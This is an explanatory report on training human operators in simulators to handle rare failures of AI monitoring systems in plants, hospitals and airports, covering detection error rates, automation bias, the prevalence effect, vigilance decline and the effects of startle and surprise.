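# Simulator training of operators for rare, high-pressure failures of AI monitoring systems

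## What an AI monitoring system does, and the terms for its errors

An AI monitoring system is software that watches a process and alerts a human operator, diagnoses problems or gives advice. It has a learned component, which is a part that engineers fit to past data instead of writing out as rules. Power companies, hospitals and airports run such systems. The operator receives the output, can check it against other information, and is responsible for acting. Simulator training prepares operators for when the software is wrong. An instructor sets up a replica of the control room, ward or checkpoint, makes the AI fail at a chosen moment, and records what the operator does. Ordinary work is poor preparation for this, because an operator may use a good system for years without seeing a serious error.

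Much of the research on operators predates today's AI and used autopilots, process controllers and alarms with fixed rules. Most of the vocabulary comes from that research, and the terms apply to learned systems with little difficulty.

### One alert, from sensor to action

In a process plant such as a water treatment works, sensors report flows, levels and pressures. A detector trained on past records of how those readings normally move together continuously predicts what they should be. Engineers call the difference between the predicted and actual readings the residual. Other software converts the residual into an anomaly score, and an alarm appears in the control room when the score passes a threshold. The operator then checks other instruments, may phone someone near the equipment, and decides whether to act.

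*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial control systems, divides this chain into stages to narrow down why a detector missed an attack. The learned model of normal operation may be out of date, the residual may be much the same during an attack as during normal operation, or the engineers may have set the wrong threshold. The operator cannot tell these failures apart, because no alarm sounds in any of them.

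Some monitoring systems rank cases by score instead of raising an alert whenever a score crosses a threshold. At the French electricity producer EDF, software scores each day's production forecasts (48 half-hourly values for the coming day) against three years of history, ranks them, and emails only the most abnormal to experts. Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Benchmarks to Production* that the short list is meant to limit alert fatigue. Because the forecasts are ranked, whether a strange one reaches an expert depends partly on how strange the others are that day.

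Hospitals use the same chain to monitor patients instead of tanks. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ran in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia from January to April 2026. Every 30 minutes, the model used 550 variables from each patient's record to estimate the risk of events such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation. When the risk crossed a preset threshold, the software logged an alert, then held back further alerts for 12 hours. The team hid the alerts from staff, so the trial tested the software without an operator. On wards where staff do receive alerts, a rapid response team acts on them. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* uses the medical terms "afferent limb" for the part of the system that detects patients at risk and "efferent limb" for the part that intervenes.

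At an airport checkpoint, an X-ray machine scans a cabin bag, and detection software draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive. The screener inspects the image and either clears the bag or sends it for a secondary search. The whole sequence can take less than 15 seconds. In a secondary search, staff open the bag or test it for explosive traces. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this arrangement, which is still current. In January 2026, Fraport, the operator of Frankfurt Airport, announced that AI detection of prohibited items was in regular use on more than 50 scanners. Checkpoint staff still make the final decision, according to Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*.

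That may be changing. World Border Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, from April 2026, gives the scanner manufacturer's description of "alarm-only viewing", in which operators skip routine image review and look only at bags that need intervention. Operators working this way cannot catch a bomb that the software has missed.

### Errors of the AI

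A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a miss is the absence of an alert when something is wrong. A wrong diagnosis is a correct alert that gives the wrong cause or remedy. For example, flow is falling as the alert says, but the display names a stuck valve as the cause when a pump bearing has failed. Instructors can deliberately produce all three errors in a simulator.

Sensitivity, or hit rate, is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful checks that trigger an alert. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. These rates vary widely between real systems. Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20% for modern explosives detection in cabin baggage. A 2026 review of hospital warning systems, *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic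 Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, lists a system with a sensitivity of 0.474 and a specificity of 0.972. It caught just under half of the events and raised a false alarm in 2.8% of the cases without an event.

The threshold is a decision criterion, the amount of evidence at which a detector switches from reporting nothing to reporting an event. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics here, treats the scores from checks with and without an event as two overlapping distributions, with the criterion as a cutoff score. Lowering the cutoff catches more events but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both misses and false alarms takes a detector that separates the two distributions more. The theory measures that separation as d′ (d-prime), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Operators have their own criterion, and a screener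 who sends every doubtful bag to be opened has a low one, whatever the software's setting.

A threshold chosen on old data may perform differently later. Tweedy and colleagues chose a threshold that had caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022, and in live use it caught 73% of 99 events. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator sees 100 checks a shift and works 200 shifts a year, which makes 20,000 checks. A real event occurs once in 10,000 checks. The AI has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, so it is a better detector than any of those above. An average year looks like this:

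| | Real event | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.9 | 200 | 202 |
| No alert | 0.1 | 19,798 | 19,798 |
| Total | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |

The operator meets about two real events and 200 false alarms a year, and one miss in ten years. About one alert in 106 is real. For an event probability p, a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

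which here gives 0.000095 / 0.010094, or 0.94%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It's easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, and the two could hardly be further apart: the AI raises a false alarm on 1% of uneventful checks, yet 99% of its alerts are false. Rarity does nearly all of the work. For half the alerts to be real at this event rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

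Only about one in 198,000 of the AI's silences is a miss. Over a ten-year career, an operator would have about a 37% chance of never encountering one, assuming that misses are independent. That assumption favors the AI, since a fault that hides one event may well hide the next.

Lowering the alert threshold would reduce misses but add many false alarms. If both spreads of scores are bell curves of equal width, this AI has a d′ of about 4. An engineer could then lower the threshold until sensitivity reached 99%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 5%. Misses would drop to one in fifty years, false alarms would rise from 200 a year to 1,000, and about one alert in 500 would be real.

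These numbers are invented, but real systems show the same pattern. In the Philadelphia unit, where about 5% of admissions included an event, 4% of the model's alerts came before an actual event. The share of correct alarms is probably far lower in baggage screening, because so few passengers carry bombs. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, which must greatly overstate the true rate, a detector with the best figures in Huegli and colleagues' range would be right in about one alarm in 670.

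### How operators respond, and how they go wrong

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is not acting or checking when it is silent. In the paper's example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, a pilot complies by treating the engine for ice when the light comes on and relies by leaving it alone while the light is off. Neither response is a fault in itself. The distinction is useful because an operator can be high on one and low on the other, and because false alarms chiefly reduce compliance while misses chiefly reduce reliance.

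An omission error happens when the operator overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, illustrate it with driver assistance, including the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. A commission error happens when the operator follows wrong advice. Their example is the US Army's Patriot missile system. They also describe a case without AI, in which people kept believing the output of the British Post Office's faulty accounting software despite substantial contrary evidence. Prosecutors brought wrongful cases against 736 sub-postmasters.

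A count of omission errors can include errors that people would have made without the software. Huegli and colleagues gave professional screeners simulated images and a simulated detector that missed a quarter of the bombs. Screeners passed 60% of the bombs the detector missed when the electronic device hiding them lay alone in a tray, and 82% when it was inside a bag. Huegli and colleagues count all of these as omission errors, but the bombs were hard to see, and screeners would have overlooked some of them unaided. Comparison with a control group that has no aid shows how many of the errors come from relying on it. The 2017 experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included such a group. When the prescribing software failed to show alerts, participants overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no alert system. Across the experiment, correct alerts cut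 errors by 58.8%, and incorrect behaviour by the software raised them by 86.6%.

Both kinds of error arise from automation bias, the operator's tendency to use the system's output instead of searching for and weighing information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a doctor may read "low risk" on the screen and stop looking for confirmation.

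Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The last element is in dispute. Some researchers infer complacency only after an error, and Merritt and colleagues consider this close to circular, because the outcome then helps define the cause. Comparing the operator's checking with an optimal rate is better in principle, but someone has to work out that rate. In the worked example, an operator who rechecked every time the system stayed silent would do 198,000 checks to find one miss. Whether skipping most of them is complacent or sensible depends on how much harm a miss does and what else the operator has to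 do.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both to where people put their attention. Complacency appeared in both experts and novices when other tasks competed with monitoring, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion rests on studies of older automation, but anyone proposing to train operators in a simulator has to address it.

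### Bainbridge's argument

The argument that automation makes the operator's job harder is older than any of these AI systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The main one is taking over when something goes wrong, yet the designers have also removed the daily work that would have kept the operator fit to do it.

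Bainbridge explained why operators who monitor an automated process may struggle to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. This skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice on taking over, when the plant is malfunctioning and needs more skill than usual to control. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in at once has no time to do this.

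Watching is no easier for operators. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, held that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. So plants install automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a plant uses the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

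This was more an argument than a set of measurements. Bainbridge reported only "some concern" that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills from its manual days, which later generations would lack. She was also writing mostly about machines that control a process, whereas many AI monitoring systems only raise an alert and leave a person to act. Skills might survive better under those systems, and Bainbridge allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of the process. But the operator in the worked example investigates 200 false alarms a year and handles two real events, and so gets a lot of practice in investigating and dismissing alerts but almost none in recovery.

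She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She noted that no one can program a simulator with a fault that no one has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She warned against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She expected the need for training to grow as automation improved, so the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

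## Why some operator failures appear only in rare events

Suppose two operators run the system from the worked example. One rechecks the instruments whenever the AI raises no alert, and the other never does. Both act promptly on alerts, so their records are identical in the nine years out of ten when the AI misses nothing.

The case for making an AI fail on purpose in a simulator generalizes from examples like this:

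1. Operators exercise their ability to catch the AI's errors only when the AI makes one.
2. The AI seldom makes one.
3. Checking that never finds anything declines.
4. So a good record in routine work says little about how an operator will perform when the AI fails.

Operators get plenty of practice with false alarms, so the argument is about misses and wrong diagnoses. Operators can rehearse parts of the job without either, such as reading gauges or searching an image, but they can't rehearse deciding which to believe when the gauges contradict the screen.

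Operators seldom encounter these errors, mainly because dangerous events are rare, and this is true even when the AI is not especially accurate. According to Huegli and colleagues, modern explosives detectors miss 10–25% of bombs, yet almost no screener will ever handle a bag containing a bomb that the detector missed. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens uses "black swan" for a failure that occurs occasionally across all users but that a typical user never encounters. The argument fits hospitals less well. The model in the Philadelphia intensive care unit missed about 27 of 99 events in roughly four months, so staff who relied on it would soon have learned that it misses events.

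Rarity alone makes an operator's record uninformative. Suppose an operator has caught the only miss in ten years. Someone who catches just 5% of misses would have a 5% chance of the same record, so by the usual statistical standard nobody could quite rule out a catch rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that an operator catches more than 90% of misses would take 29 catches in a row, or about 290 years of work. Pooling the results of 20 such operators at a plant would shorten this to 14 or 15 years, but would show only their average catch rate.

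All of that would hold even if checking never declined. Most of the evidence that it does decline comes from people who were searching images or watching simple simulated instruments, usually without any AI.

### The prevalence effect

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, or low-prevalence effect. Radiologists had worried about it for some time, but most laboratory studies of visual search put a target in half or all of the displays. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in that field to make targets rare, in 2005, and misses rose steeply. Later studies found the effect in working US airport security officers, and in drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare. Researchers have also found the effect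 hard to reduce.

In a computer game, players searched X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, the rare and common items were different objects, and the players had nothing at stake.

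Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided both problems by testing radiologists at work with the same images at two levels of prevalence. They inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's normal breast screening workload over nine months, which raised cancer prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

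| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The images carried overlays from the computer-aided detection software of the time, but these did not prevent the misses.

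The two settings differed in more than prevalence, an obvious weakness in the design that Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the readers less careful. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and reading enough normal cases to reach 1% prevalence in a laboratory would take far too long.

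Signal detection theory offers an explanation that doesn't involve carelessness. When events are rare, a doubtful image is probably harmless, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before reporting it. For an event probability p, the best place for the criterion is the score at which the evidence favors an event by a ratio of

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A searcher with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should set β at 1 when prevalence is 50%, and will then miss 16% of targets. At 1% prevalence, the β that minimizes total errors is 99, and the searcher who adopts it will miss about 90% of targets. Keeping the original criterion at 1% prevalence would be right only for a searcher who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Evans and colleagues accordingly call the prevalence effect "probably adaptive" in most natural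 circumstances, but doubt that it is in medical screening.

Their own figures don't quite fit a pure shift in criterion. If the radiologists had changed only their criterion, the extra misses should have come with a fall in false positives to about 10%, but the rate in the clinic was 20%. Perhaps they also distinguished cancers from healthy tissue less well in the clinic, although 50 healthy cases are too few to settle it. The wider literature supports a shift in criterion more clearly. The 2026 meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* found a large shift toward caution about reporting targets, but no consistent change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The difference matters for training because an operator who can no longer see the signs of a fault needs to relearn them, whereas one who sees but dismisses them needs a reason to take them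 seriously.

The same meta-analysis found larger shifts in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. The conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found the effect only with feedback. Operators often never hear about a miss, but they may still be subject to the effect. The radiologists, who already knew from years of practice how rare cancer is, missed more of the inserted cancers even though they got no feedback on the ones they missed.

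An AI monitoring system changes the prevalence of real events among the cases its operator reviews. In the worked example, one check in 10,000 involves a real event, but among checks where the AI raises no alarm, only one in 198,000 does. That is far rarer than the rarest items in the luggage game. So the better the AI, the more tempting it is for an operator who double-checks these cases to dismiss a faint sign of trouble.

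### Vigilance over a shift

The prevalence effect appears even when people can look for as long as they like. Vigilance decline is a loss of performance with time on the task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) summarizes laboratory findings that people often detect fewer signals and respond more slowly after about 15 minutes, and sooner in difficult tasks.

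Researchers disagree about why performance falls over time. According to resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which fits the finding that performance falls faster when more items arrive per minute. According to underload theory, monotony lets attention lapse. A more recent proposal is that people who inspect images save effort, deliberately or not, by speeding up and changing how readily they report a target. This would explain why baggage screeners who work for a long time often find fewer threats but also become faster and raise fewer false alarms.

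European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, apparently because of vigilance research. Buser and colleagues tested the limit at an international airport over 18 weeks. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to the usual rotation, and measured hit rates using threat images that software inserted among the real bags. Hit rates held steady at low and average workloads. Under a high workload, screeners sped up as the session went on and found fewer threats. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar decline. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) reports that performance on a simulated screening task did not fall over an hour, with or without breaks, though breaks reduced distress.

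This is good evidence against a universal 15-minute limit on attention, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit also looks too firm. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because the screeners in the field study saw a planted threat every six or seven minutes on average, and the system told them at once whether they had caught it. Finding something every few minutes gave them a reason to keep looking, which an operator waiting for the AI's one miss in ten years doesn't have. The screeners could also stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so those still working near the end of the hour were probably the ones who felt fresh.

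### Monitoring for a single failure

Watching an automated system for errors differs from searching images because the system normally does the detecting and the operator usually has other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a simulated flight task. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), the participants, who were not pilots, steered to follow a moving target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They had to notice when the automation failed to deal with a fault.

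Participants who monitored the engines themselves detected over 70% of the faults. Detection fell substantially when automation took over the monitoring and participants still had the other two tasks to do. Detection was much worse when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and this difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability.

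The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, so participants could learn to expect it. Real operators are more likely to face a first failure after a run of correct performance. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail just once. One group did all three flight tasks at once, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The group with all three tasks was worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control.

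Molloy and Parasuraman also found that more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. This happened in both the group with three tasks and the group with the simple vigilance task. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

A single failure after less than half an hour of good performance was enough to expose the problem. The experiment used older automation in a laboratory, and each participant had only one chance to detect a failure, too few to measure an individual's performance well. It also can't show the effect of ten years without a failure. But it is closer to the operator's real situation than experiments with a failure every few minutes, which probably make operators look better than they are. The result for the people who only monitored is more encouraging. It suggests that a person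 with no other tasks can keep watching a fairly complex display, though few control rooms or wards employ anyone only to monitor.

### How trust reduces checking

An operator who checks less also finds fewer of the AI's errors. If a fraction m of the AI's silences hide an event, and the operator properly checks a fraction c of all silences, the operator discovers misses in about c × m of them. To someone who goes from checking every silence to checking one in ten, the system will look ten times as reliable, and they may take that as a good reason to check even less.

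The loop is strongest where misses stay hidden. A screener who passes a smuggled knife will probably never hear of it. An operator will correct their opinion of the AI when a tank overflows or a patient's heart stops, but only after the harm is done. The speed of the loop also depends on what else the operator could be doing. In the 1993 experiment, people kept checking the automation if its reliability visibly varied or if they had no competing task. Reduced checking therefore looks more like moving attention to where it seems useful than like laziness.

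Gouraud and colleagues review evidence that fits this account. Operators look at the raw information less often when automation is running than when they control the process by hand. People who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure and put less effort into monitoring. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots with more automation and nothing to do were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated, when they could have been planning the rest of the flight.

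Mind wandering may reinforce itself. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory in which an operator who takes in less information understands the situation less well, which makes the display less interesting, so the operator takes in even less. They note that complacency might free the mind to wander, or wandering might come first and make complacency easier. Incident reports can't show which comes first. In one study of NASA's database of aviation safety reports, 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. But such reports mostly cover flights where something went wrong, and leave out the many flights where a pilot's attention drifted and nothing happened.

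### The lumberjack claim

If operators lose touch with a process because automation does the work, a higher degree of automation should make the loss worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The degree of automation depends on how far the system goes through the sequence of filtering information, diagnosing, recommending and acting, and on how much it decides for itself at each stage. An autopilot, for example, has a higher degree of automation than a warning light.

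The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). It covered 18 studies that each compared different degrees of automation on the same task. Each study measured routine performance, along with either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or the operator's situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing, what that implies and what will probably happen next. Across the studies, higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness.

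For AI monitoring systems, this would mean that a display that names the faulty pump and recommends a remedy is riskier than a plain alarm when it is wrong. Similarly, "alarm-only viewing" of baggage, in which screeners see only the images the system flags, would be riskier than putting a red frame on images that someone inspects anyway. Routine performance would also mislead a buyer comparing two systems, because the system with better routine results would leave the operator in more trouble when it failed.

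Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the meta-analysis mostly covered studies of students. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four showed no consistent pattern. With more automation, routine performance was better among airline pilots but worse in the military study. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures, which included performance after a return to manual control. These results count less against the meta-analysis than they seem to, because the method scored a study as zero whenever it found no statistically significant difference, and small studies often find none. Still, they give little support for extending the claim to professionals.

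Jamieson and Skraaning then ran the kind of test that the literature lacked. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. A computer system helped them at several degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Performance on the failure task did not get worse, and workload did not change.

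Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, partly because it had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that exists. The design had eight crews in each condition. A paired comparison of eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large, so failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that null results are still informative, and that they suspect the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. Low power doesn't as easily explain the rise in situation awareness, since the experiment did detect it.

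Wickens and colleagues doubted that measure for another reason. It relied on operators identifying which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. The crews reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted because performance did not suffer. These reports deserve some weight because the crews were professionals and may have sensed a loss of margin that the test scenarios were too easy to expose.

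The most serious objection is that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a pressure relief valve failed to close, while the computer system helping the crews kept working correctly. The lumberjack claim is about failures of the aid itself, such as recommending the wrong step or not mentioning a critical change. It is no surprise if a better aid helps people handle a plant fault, or at least does no harm. Wickens and colleagues seem to be right on this point, and they concluded only that it is still unresolved whether the claim applies to real work.

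Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation can work exactly as designed and still mislead people when a sensor feeds it bad data. An AI monitoring system could realistically fail this way. The nuclear experiment gives some reassurance that extra automation won't hurt the crew's response when a valve sticks and the AI reports it correctly. It did not test whether the crew would notice a problem when a stuck sensor causes the AI to report a healthy plant.

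## What pressure adds: stress, surprise and too many alarms

Most people in the experiments described so far were busy or bored, but no disaster was imminent. An operator who faces the AI's one miss in ten years may have only minutes to prevent one. This pressure changes how people think. It also tends to coincide with the AI's errors, because past records contain few serious upsets, so a detector trained on them is probably least dependable during an upset.

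"Pressure" can mean at least five things. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity their tasks take up. Time pressure is having less time than the task needs. An operator with a single simple job but only ten seconds to do it may be under time pressure even though their workload is low. Stress is a person's judgment that the demands on them strain or exceed their ability to cope and threaten their well-being, so two operators with the same workload can have very different levels of stress. Startle is a fast defensive reaction to something sudden and intense. The eyes blink and the shoulders rise, typically within a tenth of a second, and the heart speeds up if the threat persists. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe.

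| | Attention | Memory | Revising a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Less is left over for checking the AI | Other tasks fill working memory | The operator may never get round to it |
| Time pressure | The operator looks at fewer sources | There is less time to recall similar cases | The operator may have to act on the first explanation |
| Stress | Threatening things capture it, and switching between tasks is harder | Working memory holds less | The operator prefers familiar, simple explanations |
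| Startle | It jumps to the source of the shock | Thinking is disrupted briefly | No revision may be needed, but the stress that follows can hinder one |
| Surprise | It turns to whatever doesn't fit | Working memory is busy looking for an explanation | Surprise is what prompts the revision |

Startle and surprise are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A thunderclap is startling even when a forecast storm makes it unsurprising, while a gauge that has slowly drifted to an impossible value can surprise an operator without startling them. Surprise seems to be much more common in aviation. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023) gives counts of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle from NASA's database of aviation safety reports for 1994 to 2013. These counts depend on pilots' choice of words, so they are only a rough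 guide.

The difference matters for AI monitoring systems because a miss triggers no alarm, and a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. An operator who discovers either error is more likely to be puzzled than startled at first, unless an explosion reveals it.

### A model of startle and surprise

Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, sets out a model that she and colleagues first published in 2017. They built it for pilots, but none of its steps are specific to flying. The earlier example of a wrong diagnosis can illustrate them. Flow is falling and the AI reports a stuck valve, but a pump bearing has failed.

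1. **The ordinary cycle.** The operator notices something, interprets it, judges what it means, acts, and sees what happens next. The judgment can be fast and automatic, or slow and deliberate.
2. **The frame.** A frame is the knowledge that ties separate observations into one explanation. It includes expectations about what will happen and what to do. Here the operator's frame is "the valve is stuck", so opening the bypass should restore the flow.
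3. **Startle.** A bang from the pump hall would startle the operator, draw attention to the noise and raise stress. If the noise has an obvious explanation, the operator returns to the ordinary cycle without having to rethink anything.
4. **Surprise.** The operator opens the bypass and the flow keeps falling. If this mismatch is large enough to pass a threshold, the operator is surprised. People can overlook a small mismatch, especially when their frame makes it seem unlikely.
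5. **Making sense of it.** The operator may decide that the flow reading is wrong and keep the frame. They may add to it, for instance by supposing that the bypass is blocked too. Or they may drop it and consider the pump, which Landman calls reframing. People tend to avoid this last step, perhaps to save effort, so the model has a second threshold in front of it.
6. **Stress.** Startle raises stress, and so does realizing that one's explanation is wrong just as the situation gets more demanding. Stress then interferes with slow judgment and reframing, which are what the operator now needs most.

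According to Landman, attention normally follows a person's goals and expectations, but stress draws it to whatever looks threatening. Stressed people find it harder to ignore irrelevant information and to see how separate pieces are related. They strongly prefer familiar solutions, including following a protocol or an authority figure, and may overlook signs that these are inappropriate. An operator who abandons one frame without finding another has no basis for deciding which readings matter and ends up reacting to one after another.

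The model does not cover AI advice, but it suggests why a wrong diagnosis from the AI could be worse than none. The AI gives operators a frame before they have formed their own. If the screen still shows "stuck valve" after the bypass has failed to help, the operator has an extra reason to blame the flow meter. People under stress also favor simple, familiar answers, such as an official-looking recommendation.

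Landman applies the model to four flight incidents and accidents. In one, near Brisbane in 2013, a Boeing 737 unexpectedly climbed because the crew had selected the wrong autopilot mode. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later began to bank left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realize that it was off, probably because the explanation that had just been right was the easiest one to think of. In the 2005 crash of West Caribbean Airways Flight 708, the captain seems to have decided that the engines had failed and to have disregarded two callouts from the first officer that the aircraft was stalling. (A stall here is a loss of lift, not an engine failure.) Landman sees no sign of severe startle before that mistake, and the crew seem at first to have underestimated the danger.

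These cases make the model easier to understand, but they aren't tests of it. Landman and colleagues chose them because they seemed to illustrate parts of the model, and nobody can measure a pilot's frame from a voice recording.

### Measuring surprise and startle in a simulator

A better test is to give pilots the same problem with and without warning. Landman and colleagues tested 20 airline pilots this way, using an aerodynamic stall in a moving simulator. Although the pilots had just refreshed their stall training, the proportion who followed the recovery procedure was about 25% lower when the stall was unexpected. In an earlier study by Schroeder and colleagues, which Landman reviews, pilots were expecting some other event when a stall came, and 78% made errors in a recovery they had practiced many times. That study didn't include an expected stall for comparison, so we can't tell how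 many of the errors were due to surprise.

All 20 pilots in Landman's experiment made one mistake whether or not they expected the stall, so surprise had little to do with it. The procedure calls for pilots to lower the nose before leveling the wings, but they leveled the wings without waiting, evidently out of a habit strong enough to override a recent refresher.

Landman also tested whether a wrong expectation can distort what people see, in two experiments with non-pilots, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft. Participants were misled about which way the aircraft was banking, then had to level the wings using the artificial horizon, which shows the aircraft's tilt. The false expectation led them to misread the instrument and steer the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for the errors to have come from being overwhelmed, and some took a long time to correct themselves. This is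 worrying for anyone who relies on an operator to check the AI against other instruments, because an operator who already believes the AI's account may look at the right gauge and misread it.

A newer experiment points more toward startle. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots each fly eight scenarios in a simulated light aircraft. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank display and a false stall warning. During each one, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower responses indicated that the event was taking up more mental capacity. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

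Each extra point on the startle rating was associated with a slowdown of 49 milliseconds, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between scenarios. The surprise rating had no significant association with speed, and neither rating predicted accuracy.

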